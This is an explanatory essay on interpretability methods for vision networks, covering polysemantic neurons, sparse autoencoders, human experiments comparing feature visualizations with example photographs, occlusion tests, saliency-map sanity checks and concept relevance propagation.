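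Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a dog produces activations of (1, 0), a cat (0, 1) and a car (0.7, 0.7). To recover the dog, the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives 1 for a dog and 0 for a car. To recover the car, it multiplies both activations by 0.7, adds them and subtracts 0.7, which gives 0.28 for a car and 0 for a dog or a cat alone. So two neurons can carry three features, as long as dogs and cats don't appear together. If they do, the activations are (1, 1) and the car signal is 0.7, stronger than the 0.28 for a real car.

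In this layer, the first neuron's visualization shows a dog and the second's shows a cat. Both neurons also respond to cars at 70% of their maximum activation. Someone who looked at every neuron's visualization would conclude that the layer doesn't represent cars, even though the next layer can easily detect cars from the layer's activations.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about why polysemantic units exist. The car circuit is good evidence that it happens, since the weights first form a clean car detector and then combine it with dog features, but this is only one circuit in one network. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) calls superposition a leading explanation, not an established one.

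If the hypothesis is right, better pictures of single channels won't solve the problem, because the channel is the wrong thing to visualize. Polysemanticity also makes connections hard to study. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They hoped for a way to "unfold" a network into units with single meanings, or to train one without polysemantic units. *PURE* (2024) attempts something like unfolding by splitting a neuron according to the circuits that feed it. Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders.

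### Does visualizing sparse autoencoder directions solve the problem?

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds a layer's activations $v$ from a few of them:

$$\hat v = b + \sum_i \phi_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|v-\hat v\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\phi_i|.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the activation of direction $i$, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many directions. In the two-neuron layer, rebuilding a car from the dog and cat directions takes activations of 0.7 each, or 1.4 in total. A separate car direction of length 1 needs an activation of only 0.99, so the penalty favours giving cars their own direction. To visualize direction $i$, the program maximises $\phi_i$ instead of a channel's activation.

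The example also shows how this can go wrong. A dog and a cat together produce (1, 1), and the sparsest reconstruction of that uses only the car direction, at about 1.4. If no photograph contains both animals, the direction's top photographs will all be cars. But an optimiser can produce an image of a dog beside a cat, which activates the direction more strongly than any car does.

Gorton's encouraging 2024 results for InceptionV1 included new curve detectors at angles for which no single neuron existed. One mixed3b neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features. Two detected one curve each, and the third still detected both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also means that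 how many things a feature appears to detect depends on a chosen setting. Gorton presented these examples in a very early report, without a systematic test.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each unit by the average similarity between pairs of photographs, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the unit strongly. The highest score for any original neuron was 0.01 in each of the CLIP layers studied. For one type of sparse autoencoder, the highest scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 and generally rose with the number of directions. When people were asked which of two sets of photographs was more uniform, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders can find much purer units than the original neurons, but the highest scores don't show how pure a typical unit is. The score also favours strong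 responses, since a pair of photographs at 30% of the maximum gets only 9% of the weight of a pair at the maximum. It compares photographs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether an optimised image would resemble them.

Such images may still be worth making, because photographs have the same weakness for directions as they do for channels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* objects that explanations based on a direction's top photographs rely on correlational evidence. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that these photographs may fail to explain features that aren't confined to one part of the image.

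*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compared optimised images of raw channels and sparse autoencoder features in the same layer of Stable Diffusion. The clearest success was feature 9984. The photographs that activated it most had no object or texture in common, but its optimised images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. These strokes made it easy to notice that the photographs shared the same diagonal composition. Optimising images for another feature produced human figures at two of the three stages of image generation examined, but at the third it produced plain images much like the starting images.

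Both kinds of run ended in noise unless they started from an image that Stable Diffusion had generated with the chosen feature artificially strengthened. For feature 9984, the starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the diagonal probably came from the optimisation.

The paper attributes any difference between the two kinds of image to the autoencoder, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this because the final settings also differed. For example, only the raw channels had a roughness penalty and smoothed gradients, while only the autoencoder features had a penalty that kept the image's overall statistics normal. The researchers tuned these settings and judged the results by eye, and they accept that individual features may still be multifaceted. The autoencoder also didn't close the gap between extreme and ordinary responses. Feature 9984 reached 10.6 on an optimised image, but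 at most 3 to 4 in normal operation.

A clear visualization is also weak evidence that a direction is special. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found in 2017 that even random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. A convincing test would have people judge visualizations of both autoencoder directions and random directions without knowing which were which.

Some studies assume that each unit corresponds to a single concept, which would need to be tested. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers "so each tested unit corresponds to a single concept", and showed people MACO images of the autoencoder directions together with photographs and heatmaps. *ADAPT* (2026), which optimises text to activate autoencoder features in language models, makes the more careful claim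 that these features are more monosemantic than individual neurons.

Even perfectly pure directions wouldn't by themselves explain a channel. By the formula above, the activation of channel $c$ is

$$v_c = b_c + \sum_i \phi_i d_{ic} + e_c,$$

where $d_{ic}$ is the part of direction $i$ that lies along the channel and $e_c$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. A full account of the channel needs a picture for every direction that contributes much to it. For one early InceptionV1 neuron, Gorton's list included brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex patterns of stripes.

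The error $e_c$ can be large. Colin and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained 71% to 90% of the variation in the layers they studied. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, visualized autoencoder features from a network trained on pictures of nerve cells, and judged that the images matched real structures such as mitochondria clustered around the nucleus. The autoencoder they used for interpretation left 72% of the variation unexplained. A simple classifier still reached 88% accuracy with its features, compared with 90% for the original network, so the unexplained part may matter little for telling the cells apart, but visualizing the autoencoder's directions cannot show it.

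The directions also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network, changing only the seed, and counted a direction as reproduced if the second autoencoder had one within 60 degrees of it. That is a generous standard, since perpendicular directions are 90 degrees apart. By this measure, 84% of the directions were reproduced for DINOv2, but only about half for CLIP and DINOv3.

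## Do the images help people predict what activates a channel, and do photographs help more?

A set of images can omit much of what a channel responds to and still be useful if people who have seen the images can tell which photographs will activate the channel. Borowski and colleagues were the first to measure how well people can do this for channels in the middle of a network. They included photographs only as a simple baseline, and to their surprise the photographs helped more than the synthetic images.

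### One trial

In a synthetic trial for a typical channel, such as channel 486 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, a participant sees nine reference images on each side of a screen. The images on one side are feature visualizations, which activate the channel very strongly. The images on the other side come from the same procedure run in reverse, which pushes the activation as low as possible. Two photographs appear between the two sets, and the participant has to pick the one that also activates the channel strongly.

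For this channel, the high-activation images contain eyes and earthy colours, while the low-activation images contain eyes and shapes like limbs. Of the two photographs, the right answer is the one of a frog, which looks a bit like both sets of images. Eight out of ten participants answered correctly for this channel with synthetic references, and nine out of ten with photographs as references, though each participant saw different photographs.

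Participants click a number from 1 to 3 next to the photograph they choose, which also records how confident they are. They can take as long as they like, and a green frame marks the correct photograph after they answer. Participants don't need to know what a channel is; the researchers told those without a technical background that they were looking for the "favorite images" of a computer program.

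To choose the photographs, the researchers ran 50,000 ImageNet images through the network and ranked them by the channel's average activation. They recorded activations before the network replaced negative values with 0, so the lowest ones were negative. The correct test photograph came from ranks 91 to 110, and the wrong one from the bottom 20. Any reference photographs came from the same two ends of the ranking.

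These choices make the task as easy as possible, because Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper limit on how helpful the images could be. Their accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with more ordinary photographs.

### Results on InceptionV1

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels in each of three conditions. They were right 82±4% of the time with synthetic references and 92±2% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the synthetic images do contain information about the channels.

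Because guessing gives 50%, the raw accuracies look better than they are. Suppose people know the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

If people either know the answer or guess between two options, 82% accuracy corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% corresponds to 84%. This is a simplification, since people often have a hunch that is better than a guess, but it makes scores easier to compare.

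The second experiment had 23 participants, 80 channels and four arrangements of reference images. Participants saw either one or nine highly activating images, with or without the same number of low-activation images. Photographs helped more than feature visualizations in all four arrangements. The table gives the accuracies that Borowski and colleagues report in figures, along with the corresponding values of $k$.

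| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs | $k$, synthetic | $k$, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low (first experiment) | 82±4% | 92±2% | 64% | 84% |
| Nine high and nine low (second experiment) | 72±4% | 91±3% | 44% | 82% |
| One high (second experiment) | 64±5% | 73±4% | 28% | 46% |

The abstract gives 65% rather than 64% for a single synthetic image. The last row is the most relevant to readers of research articles that illustrate each channel with one feature visualization. Under favourable conditions, such an image lets people identify the right photograph only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

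The experiments in the first two rows used the same arrangement, but accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower in the second, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed. The margins in the table are two standard errors across participants, so they don't fully reflect the effect of choosing different channels. The usefulness of synthetic images probably varies more than ±4% suggests.

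Going from one reference image to the full set of eighteen also raised accuracy more with photographs (18 points) than with synthetic images (8 points).

### Speed, expertise and choice of channel

Participants in the first experiment also answered faster with photographs, by about 3.7 seconds on average when they were correct, and more often said they were very confident. Some found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive these images were as explanations of photographs, and the average rating was neutral.

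Photographs helped more than synthetic images in most of the network's layers. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to be easier to use in the early layers, but they weren't. For one channel in mixed3a, the reference photographs clearly separated horizontal stripes from vertical ones, whereas the line directions in the synthetic images looked random. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to the diversity term and to settings not tuned to the layer.

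Expertise made no significant difference. In the second experiment, ten participants knew about convolutional networks and thirteen did not, and both groups did better with photographs. Lack of training in reading synthetic images therefore seems unlikely to be the only reason people did worse with them.

Another worry was that researchers publish only the clearest visualizations. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from a selection by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. People did slightly better on these channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined both kinds of reference image (p = 0.035). Nine channels are too few to measure a small effect well, but hand-picking doesn't appear to make a large difference. People also did better with photographs than with visualizations on the hand-picked channels.

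Photographs weren't more helpful for every channel. For one channel in mixed4d, only four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images, compared with nine with photographs. For one in mixed5b, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel is a small sample. In both cases, though, the less helpful set of references looked more varied, which may have made it harder to see what the images had in common. Borowski and colleagues suggested that showing both kinds together might help, but they did not test this.

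### Does the result hold for other networks?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on nine networks, including InceptionV1, that differed in size, design and training data. They chose 84 units at random from each network and recruited at least 63 online workers per network and type of reference image, so that 30 different people judged each unit. The largest training set had 400 million images, compared with about a million for ImageNet.

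A fair comparison required new synthetic images. Researchers had developed the usual settings mainly for InceptionV1, but the best settings varied between networks and sometimes between units in the same layer. The team therefore wrote a program to choose the settings. It kept optimising until the gradients stopped shrinking, then looked for the strongest diversity term that still produced images that activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

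They did this for only seven of the networks. The other two were vision transformers, for which the standard method gave incoherent images. A published adaptation of the method added so much noise to the image that the team thought it amounted to a random search, so they did not use the adaptation.

People scored higher with photographs (about 80%) than with synthetic images for all seven networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger networks or datasets, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With synthetic images, people tended to score lower on more accurate classifiers. So the evidence from InceptionV1 may overstate how well feature visualization works in general.

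Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist faint alterations designed to fool it, was the only change that clearly made synthetic images more helpful. A network trained this way should have fewer of the speckle patterns that regularisation has to suppress. People scored significantly higher with synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 than with those from the ordinary version. But photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for the adversarially trained network.

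When people saw photographs, their confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones for almost every network, but with synthetic images this held for two networks at most. So people who rely on feature visualizations may not notice when they have misread them.

### Less extreme photographs

Both studies took their test photographs from the far ends of the activation range, where most photographs a network processes don't fall. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore made the task harder for units in ResNet50 and in a version of it trained with CLIP's method on the larger dataset. They kept the reference images but took the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding point at the low end. In a dataset of about 1.28 million images, a photograph at the 99th percentile is still among the 13,000 or so that activate the unit most.

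This small change brought accuracy with synthetic images close to 50%. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The team didn't test synthetic images at those percentiles. The units that were easiest in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

The harder test would be unfair if a channel responded to different things at different strengths. For example, if a channel responds most strongly to cat faces and a little less strongly to cars, reference images of cats can't help anyone recognise a car. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting the distribution of activations for 15 InceptionV1 channels. Each distribution had a single smooth hump, without separate peaks at the high end, so they concluded that the harder test photographs probably involved the same kind of behaviour as the reference images.

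This check is not very convincing. If cats give activations of 8 to 10 and cars give 6 to 9, the combined distribution can easily have a single hump. The plotted channels also came from a different network. But even if the harder test mixes several kinds of content, someone who has seen only a unit's strongest responses still can't reliably predict how it will respond to slightly less extreme photographs.

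### What people can work out from the low-activation images

People can sometimes choose the right photograph without knowing what the channel detects. Suppose the low-activation references all show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs. The other photograph must then be the answer. Several participants told Borowski and colleagues that they had used this strategy.

In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating the task for two of the networks from the 2023 study, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the highly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around position 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit, so anyone who relied on understanding the unit should have scored 50%.

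For ResNet50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Both results are significantly above chance, so elimination raises scores, by different amounts for different networks.

Subtracting control scores can change which network looks easier to interpret. With proper references, the 2023 scores were 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet50 looked easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's control score, which left 23 points for ResNet50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, reversing the ranking.

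The reversal depends on the decision to subtract, however. Subtraction penalises ResNet50 for having less room to improve, since a score can rise by at most 40 points from 60% but by 46.4 points from 53.6%. An alternative is to extend the earlier formula. Let $e$ be the share of trials that people solve by elimination, and let $k$ now be the share of the remaining trials that they solve using the highly activating images. If they guess in all other trials, their accuracy is

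$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-e)(1-k).$$

In the control, $k$ is 0, so ResNet50's score of 60.0% means that $e$ is 20%, and ViT-B/32's score of 53.6% means that $e$ is about 7%. With these values and the original scores, the formula gives a $k$ of 57.5% for ResNet50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The two networks are nearly tied by this calculation, so it is safest not to treat the three-point difference in the original test as evidence that either is easier to interpret.

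### Does the advantage of photographs survive?

The control casts doubt on every absolute score from trials with low-activation references, including the 82% and 92% from the first InceptionV1 experiment, because participants probably reached some of the correct answers by elimination. The control's implications for the comparison between synthetic images and photographs are less clear.

Elimination could favour photographs. A low-activation photograph of corn looks much more like another photograph of corn than a synthetic image does, so people should find it easier to match to the wrong test photograph and rule that one out. Colin and colleagues applied their correction to scores from trials with reference photographs, and did not report how much elimination synthetic images allow.

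But elimination probably doesn't explain the whole difference. People also scored higher with photographs in Borowski and colleagues' two arrangements without low-activation references, where they couldn't use this strategy. When shown one highly activating image, they scored 73% for photographs and 64% for feature visualizations. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the gap is smaller and the margins of error just meet at 69%.

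Suppose that elimination never works with synthetic images, which is the least favourable assumption for photographs. People would then have to score about 78% in a control like the 2026 one for elimination to explain the entire gap in the first experiment, and about 84% for it to explain the entire gap in the second. The highest control score that Colin and colleagues found was 60%.

This is an inference, because the control didn't cover InceptionV1 and the formula assumes that trials people can solve by elimination are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest. But the difference between 60% and 78% is so large that the assumptions would have to be badly wrong for photographs to lose their lead. The published accuracies are probably too high, and the gap may be somewhat exaggerated, but photographs probably do help people more in this task.

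### Is the test biased towards photographs?

A more serious objection is that the test images are also photographs. Reference photographs resemble them in lighting, backgrounds and typical subjects, so people may match the two more easily for reasons that have little to do with the channel.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two reasons for testing with natural images. First, people mostly want explanations of how networks behave on such images. Second, supporters of feature visualization present its independence from natural images as a strength, because the method is supposed to isolate what a unit responds to. If it did this well, people should be able to use the visualizations to predict responses to photographs.

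The first reason is a good one for anybody choosing a tool to predict which ImageNet photographs will activate a channel strongly, because it doesn't matter to them why reference photographs work better. The second reason is less persuasive, because people can predict responses without knowing their cause, as with the curve detector that looks like a clock detector. The correct test photograph comes from the same end of the same dataset's activation range as the reference photographs, so it will often contain the same accompanying objects. Someone who has identified the real cause from a synthetic image therefore has little advantage. They would have more if the test included photographs that separate the cause from those objects, such as curves on something other than a clock.

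Later work on automating the test supports this concern. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that only compares how similar images look. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers fitted to human judgments. For each test photograph, the program calculates its average similarity to the highly activating reference images and subtracts its average similarity to the low-activation ones. It then selects the photograph with the larger difference.

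For example, suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the high-activation references and 0.3 to the low-activation ones, a difference of 0.3. The other photograph has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of −0.1. The program picks the correct photograph because its difference is larger, and the gap of 0.4 between the two differences determines the confidence of that choice. Averaging this confidence over 20 trials gives the unit's score.

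Across the units in the 2023 study, this score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 when the references were photographs. Because the human answers contain some random variation, even a perfect predictor would be expected to reach only about 0.82. The team also used the program to pick units that nobody had tested. A new group of 236 people did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest, as predicted.

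The program uses only the images and doesn't identify what the references have in common. Its scores closely match human accuracy, so overall resemblance between the reference and test images is enough to predict how well people do. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of understanding, though people may not solve the task the way the program does. A test that rewards resemblance also clearly favors photographs.

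The experiments therefore support using photographs to predict which other photographs from the same dataset will strongly activate a channel. They don't settle whether photographs or synthetic images better show what causes the response. Zimmermann and colleagues tested that separately in 2021 by covering parts of photographs.

### Could better synthetic images catch up?

Synthetic images may give weaker results because they are too extreme. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, they nearly always produced about ten times as much activation as the reference photographs. The team tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation matched the photographs', but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so they were not a promising replacement.

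Geirhos and colleagues suggest a different explanation: the network may process synthetic images differently from photographs. If so, making the synthetic images easier to read wouldn't necessarily help people predict responses to photographs.

Both the 2020 and the 2023 comparisons used versions of the 2017 method, and newer methods might do better. MACO, a newer method, did better than the older one, but Fel and colleagues didn't include photographs as references when they tested it, so their results don't show whether it helps people as much as photographs do. In Colin and colleagues' main 2026 study, people had to point to features or describe them. Every participant saw visualizations and photographs together, so that study can't be used to compare the two either.

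## Do the images show what causes a response, and do attribution methods show it better?

People can score well on forced-choice tests just by noticing that two images look alike, so a high score doesn't show that they know what causes a channel to respond. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested causal understanding more directly by covering part of a photograph and asking people to predict the effect on the channel.

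### The covered-photograph experiment

Each trial started with a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1. A program placed a 90×90-pixel square, about a sixth of the image, at every possible position and recorded the channel's activation. It kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square in the position that produced the lowest activation and one with it in the position that produced the highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the channel more.

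Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives an activation of 10. Placing the square over the dog's head lowers the activation to 3, while placing it over the grass lowers it only to 9. Someone who has learned from the reference images that the channel detects dogs' heads will choose the copy with the grass covered. Both copies come from the same photograph, so overall resemblance to the references helps much less than in the forced-choice tests.

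The team sampled channels from nine layers and recruited 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions. One group saw nine feature visualizations and another saw nine dataset examples. A third saw five dataset examples and four visualizations. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the channel's response, and a control group saw no references. Two of the researchers also did the trials in every condition as experts.

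| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67±4% | 69±5% |
| Photographs | 67±3% | 73±3% |
| Both | 67±3% | 68±4% |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66±3% | 70±4% |
| None | 60±3% | 62±3% |

All four kinds of reference helped the crowd workers significantly, and no kind helped significantly more than another. The help was small. If people without references know the answer in 20% of trials and guess in the rest, they score 60%. They would score 67% if the visualizations gave them the answer in about 18% of the trials where they would otherwise guess.

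The experts did slightly better with photographs than with visualizations, but the margins of error overlap, and scores from two people who designed the experiment are a poor basis for ranking the reference images. The scores are more useful as a check on the crowd workers. The experts fully understood the task and did only one to six points better, so carelessness can't explain much of the crowd workers' low accuracy.

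Zimmermann and colleagues also tried simple strategies that use no information about the channel. Always choosing the copy with the square further from the centre gave 49%. Choosing the copy that left the main object more visible gave 63%, although the researchers filled in random answers for about a third of the trials because they weren't confident which object was the main one. Choosing the copy whose square covered the less eye-catching part, according to a model of where people look, gave 61%. Choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch gave 63%, which is within four points of the score of people who had studied nine feature visualizations.

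People who saw the visualizations also often disagreed with each other. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.14 among people who saw visualizations, 0.33 among those who saw photographs and 0.28 in the control group, which saw nothing. If both answers are equally common, two people gave the same answer in 57%, 67% and 64% of trials, respectively. The visualizations made people slightly more accurate than the control group but less consistent, probably because different people read different things into the same pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that familiarity with photographs makes people use them more consistently.

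### What covering part of a photograph can reveal

Covering a patch of an image shows that a channel's response depends on something in that patch, but it doesn't show what that something is. For example, someone who mistakes the curve detector 3b:379 for a clock detector will correctly predict that covering part of a round clock's rim with a square lowers the activation, so this test can't expose the mistake.

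A square 90 pixels wide will often cover both a dog's eye and the face around it, so the experiment gave feature visualization little chance to show its supposed advantage in telling the two apart. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover whatever drives the response.

Covering one thing at a time can also miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the response. Suppose a channel's activation is 8 whenever a photograph contains a wheel, a headlight or both. In a photograph with both, covering only one leaves the activation at 8, so neither appears to matter, even though covering both would remove the response.

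The square can add something for the channel to respond to. The team gave it the average colour of the pixels underneath, which makes it invisible on an even background. But if it covers a black cat and some of the white wall behind it, the square is grey, and the toy edge filter from earlier would respond to its right-hand border.

Some trials were hard because the position of the square made little difference to the channel's activation. Accuracy tended to rise with the gap between the two activations, measured relative to the activation of the uncovered photograph. This correlation was 0.49 across all conditions for one of the two types of channel tested, and weaker for the other. People did well on one channel that seems to respond to yellow and black, but scored close to 50% on many others.

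These weaknesses limit what we can conclude from the tie between photographs and visualizations. It may mean that photographs led in Borowski and colleagues' test partly because they resembled the test images, or only that covering patches is too blunt a method to detect a difference. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the claim that optimised images show causes better than photographs do. It also doesn't refute the weaker claim that optimised images show some causes, because people did better with them than with nothing.

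### What attribution maps show, and how they fail

To make the trials, the researchers found the patches that mattered to the channel by sliding a square over each photograph and recording how far the activation fell at each position. This method, called occlusion, is one of the oldest ways to compute an attribution map. Anyone who only wants to know where in a photograph a response comes from can run this calculation instead of guessing from reference images.

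Occlusion needs one pass through the network for every position of the square. Many other methods use the gradient, which needs only one backward pass to compute. The simplest map shows the gradient itself, and another common map multiplies the gradient by the pixel values.

The toy edge filter shows how these two differ. Its gradient is −1 for the left column, 0 for the middle and +1 for the right, whatever the image. On a patch with a black left column (0) and two white columns (1), multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives 0, 0 and +1 in each row. These values add up to 3, the filter's activation, so the map divides the whole response among the pixels. But the black pixels are assigned 0, even though the activation would fall to 0 if they were white.

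That zero also doesn't depend on the filter's weights. If the weights were random, black pixels would still get 0, and the map would still show the outline of any white shape on a black background. A viewer could easily mistake that outline for something the network had detected.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests to catch this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

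Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and got pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

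The results for gradient times input, and for a related method called integrated gradients, depended on how the team compared the maps. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. But the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) stresses this disagreement between the correlation and the visual impression, and counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

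Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that a map is right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because different weights would give different speckle.

Later methods have done better. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) tested maps from a method that learns which parts of an image to mask. The maps passed the weight randomisation test and a harder one, in which the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifier's accuracy fell steeply, as it should if those pixels had carried the useful information. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that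 the maps of its own vision transformer also change greatly when the weights are random. In both cases, the developers tested their own method.

All these tests used class predictions. To test an attribution map for a channel in the middle of a network, the randomisation would have to start at the channel's own layer instead of at the output. Later layers don't affect the channel's activation, so randomising them would leave even a perfect map unchanged.

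Feature visualizations need the same test. VITAL's class images would fail its first step, because they don't depend on the class unit's weights.

### Choosing examples by relevance

Attribution maps show only where in an image a feature is, so *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) combines them with example photographs that show what the feature is.

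Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of a class and passes it back through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. Suppose the "dog" score is 8. A fur channel with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 6, and an eye channel with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1 contributes 2. These contributions are the channels' relevances. The program then divides each channel's relevance among the units in the layer below, and continues down to the pixels.

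Ordinary relevance propagation adds up the relevance from all channels in one map, where fur and eyes overlap. Concept relevance propagation sets the relevance of every channel in the layer except one to zero before continuing. Keeping only the fur channel produces a map that shows where the fur was in the photograph and accounts for 6 of the 8 points.

To show what the channel detects, Achtibat and colleagues add photographs selected by relevance instead of activation. Suppose a photograph of a rug gives the fur channel an activation of 10, but the weight from this channel to the class "rug" is only 0.1, so the relevance is 1. The photograph of the dog has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 6. Selecting by relevance therefore picks the dog, even though the rug has the stronger activation. The program then crops each chosen photograph to the parts that the channel's map marks as relevant.

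The two searches can lead to different interpretations. In the classifier VGG-16, one group of channels was relevant in the watermarked area of photographs of safes. The photographs that most activated these channels suggested that the channels detect white strokes. The photographs with the greatest relevance suggested that the network uses them mainly for strokes in written characters. One of these channels also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads.

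To check this, the team switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark area one after another and recorded the network's confidence. The channels helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. This test is stronger evidence about the channels' role in that prediction than any collection of examples, because it measures the effect of removing them.

But relevance shows only what the network uses a channel for when it classifies images, so it leaves out anything the channel responds to but later layers ignore. In the invented example, the rug activates the fur channel more than twice as strongly as the dog does, yet it may not appear among the photographs chosen by relevance. Someone who wants to know what activates a channel needs both this set and the set chosen by activation.

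To examine what activates an inner unit, researchers can start the same calculation from that unit instead of from a class. Görgün and colleagues do this in VITAL's relevance weighting.

Relevance propagation also needs the checks described above. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of it is equivalent to gradient times input in a common type of network without bias terms. The maps from gradient times input kept the outline of the bird.

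Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations by asking people a question with a known answer. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw an explanation of a prediction and had to say whether the border had influenced it.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance, with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
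| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing, but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. They also rated those maps among the clearest, while the concept explanations were rated least clear. So neither confidence nor perceived clarity is a good guide to whether an explanation has worked.

The concept explanations have a large and statistically convincing advantage for this task. But the participants knew in advance to look for the border, which is much easier than finding an unknown problem. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples, and no participant saw examples chosen by activation. It therefore supports using the maps and examples together, but doesn't show that choosing the examples by relevance helped.

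### Exaggerating what is already in a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin et al., 2024) combines the two approaches differently. It starts the optimisation from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever the channel responds to in it. If the channel responds to a curtain because its folds look like the side of a truck, the optimisation should make them look more like one.

DeepDream also started from photographs, and it filled them with eyes and animals that had nothing to do with the original. To prevent this, Hamblin and colleagues penalise changes to how an early layer responds:

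$$\max_x \; f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\, \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert.$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph and $h$ gives the activations of the early layer. The random transformation $\tau$ crops the image and adds noise, with the same crop for both versions. The program averages the result over 16 such transformations at every step. New objects appear all over the picture if $\lambda$ is too small, and nothing visible changes if it is too large. The useful range differs between networks but is about the same across photographs for a given network.

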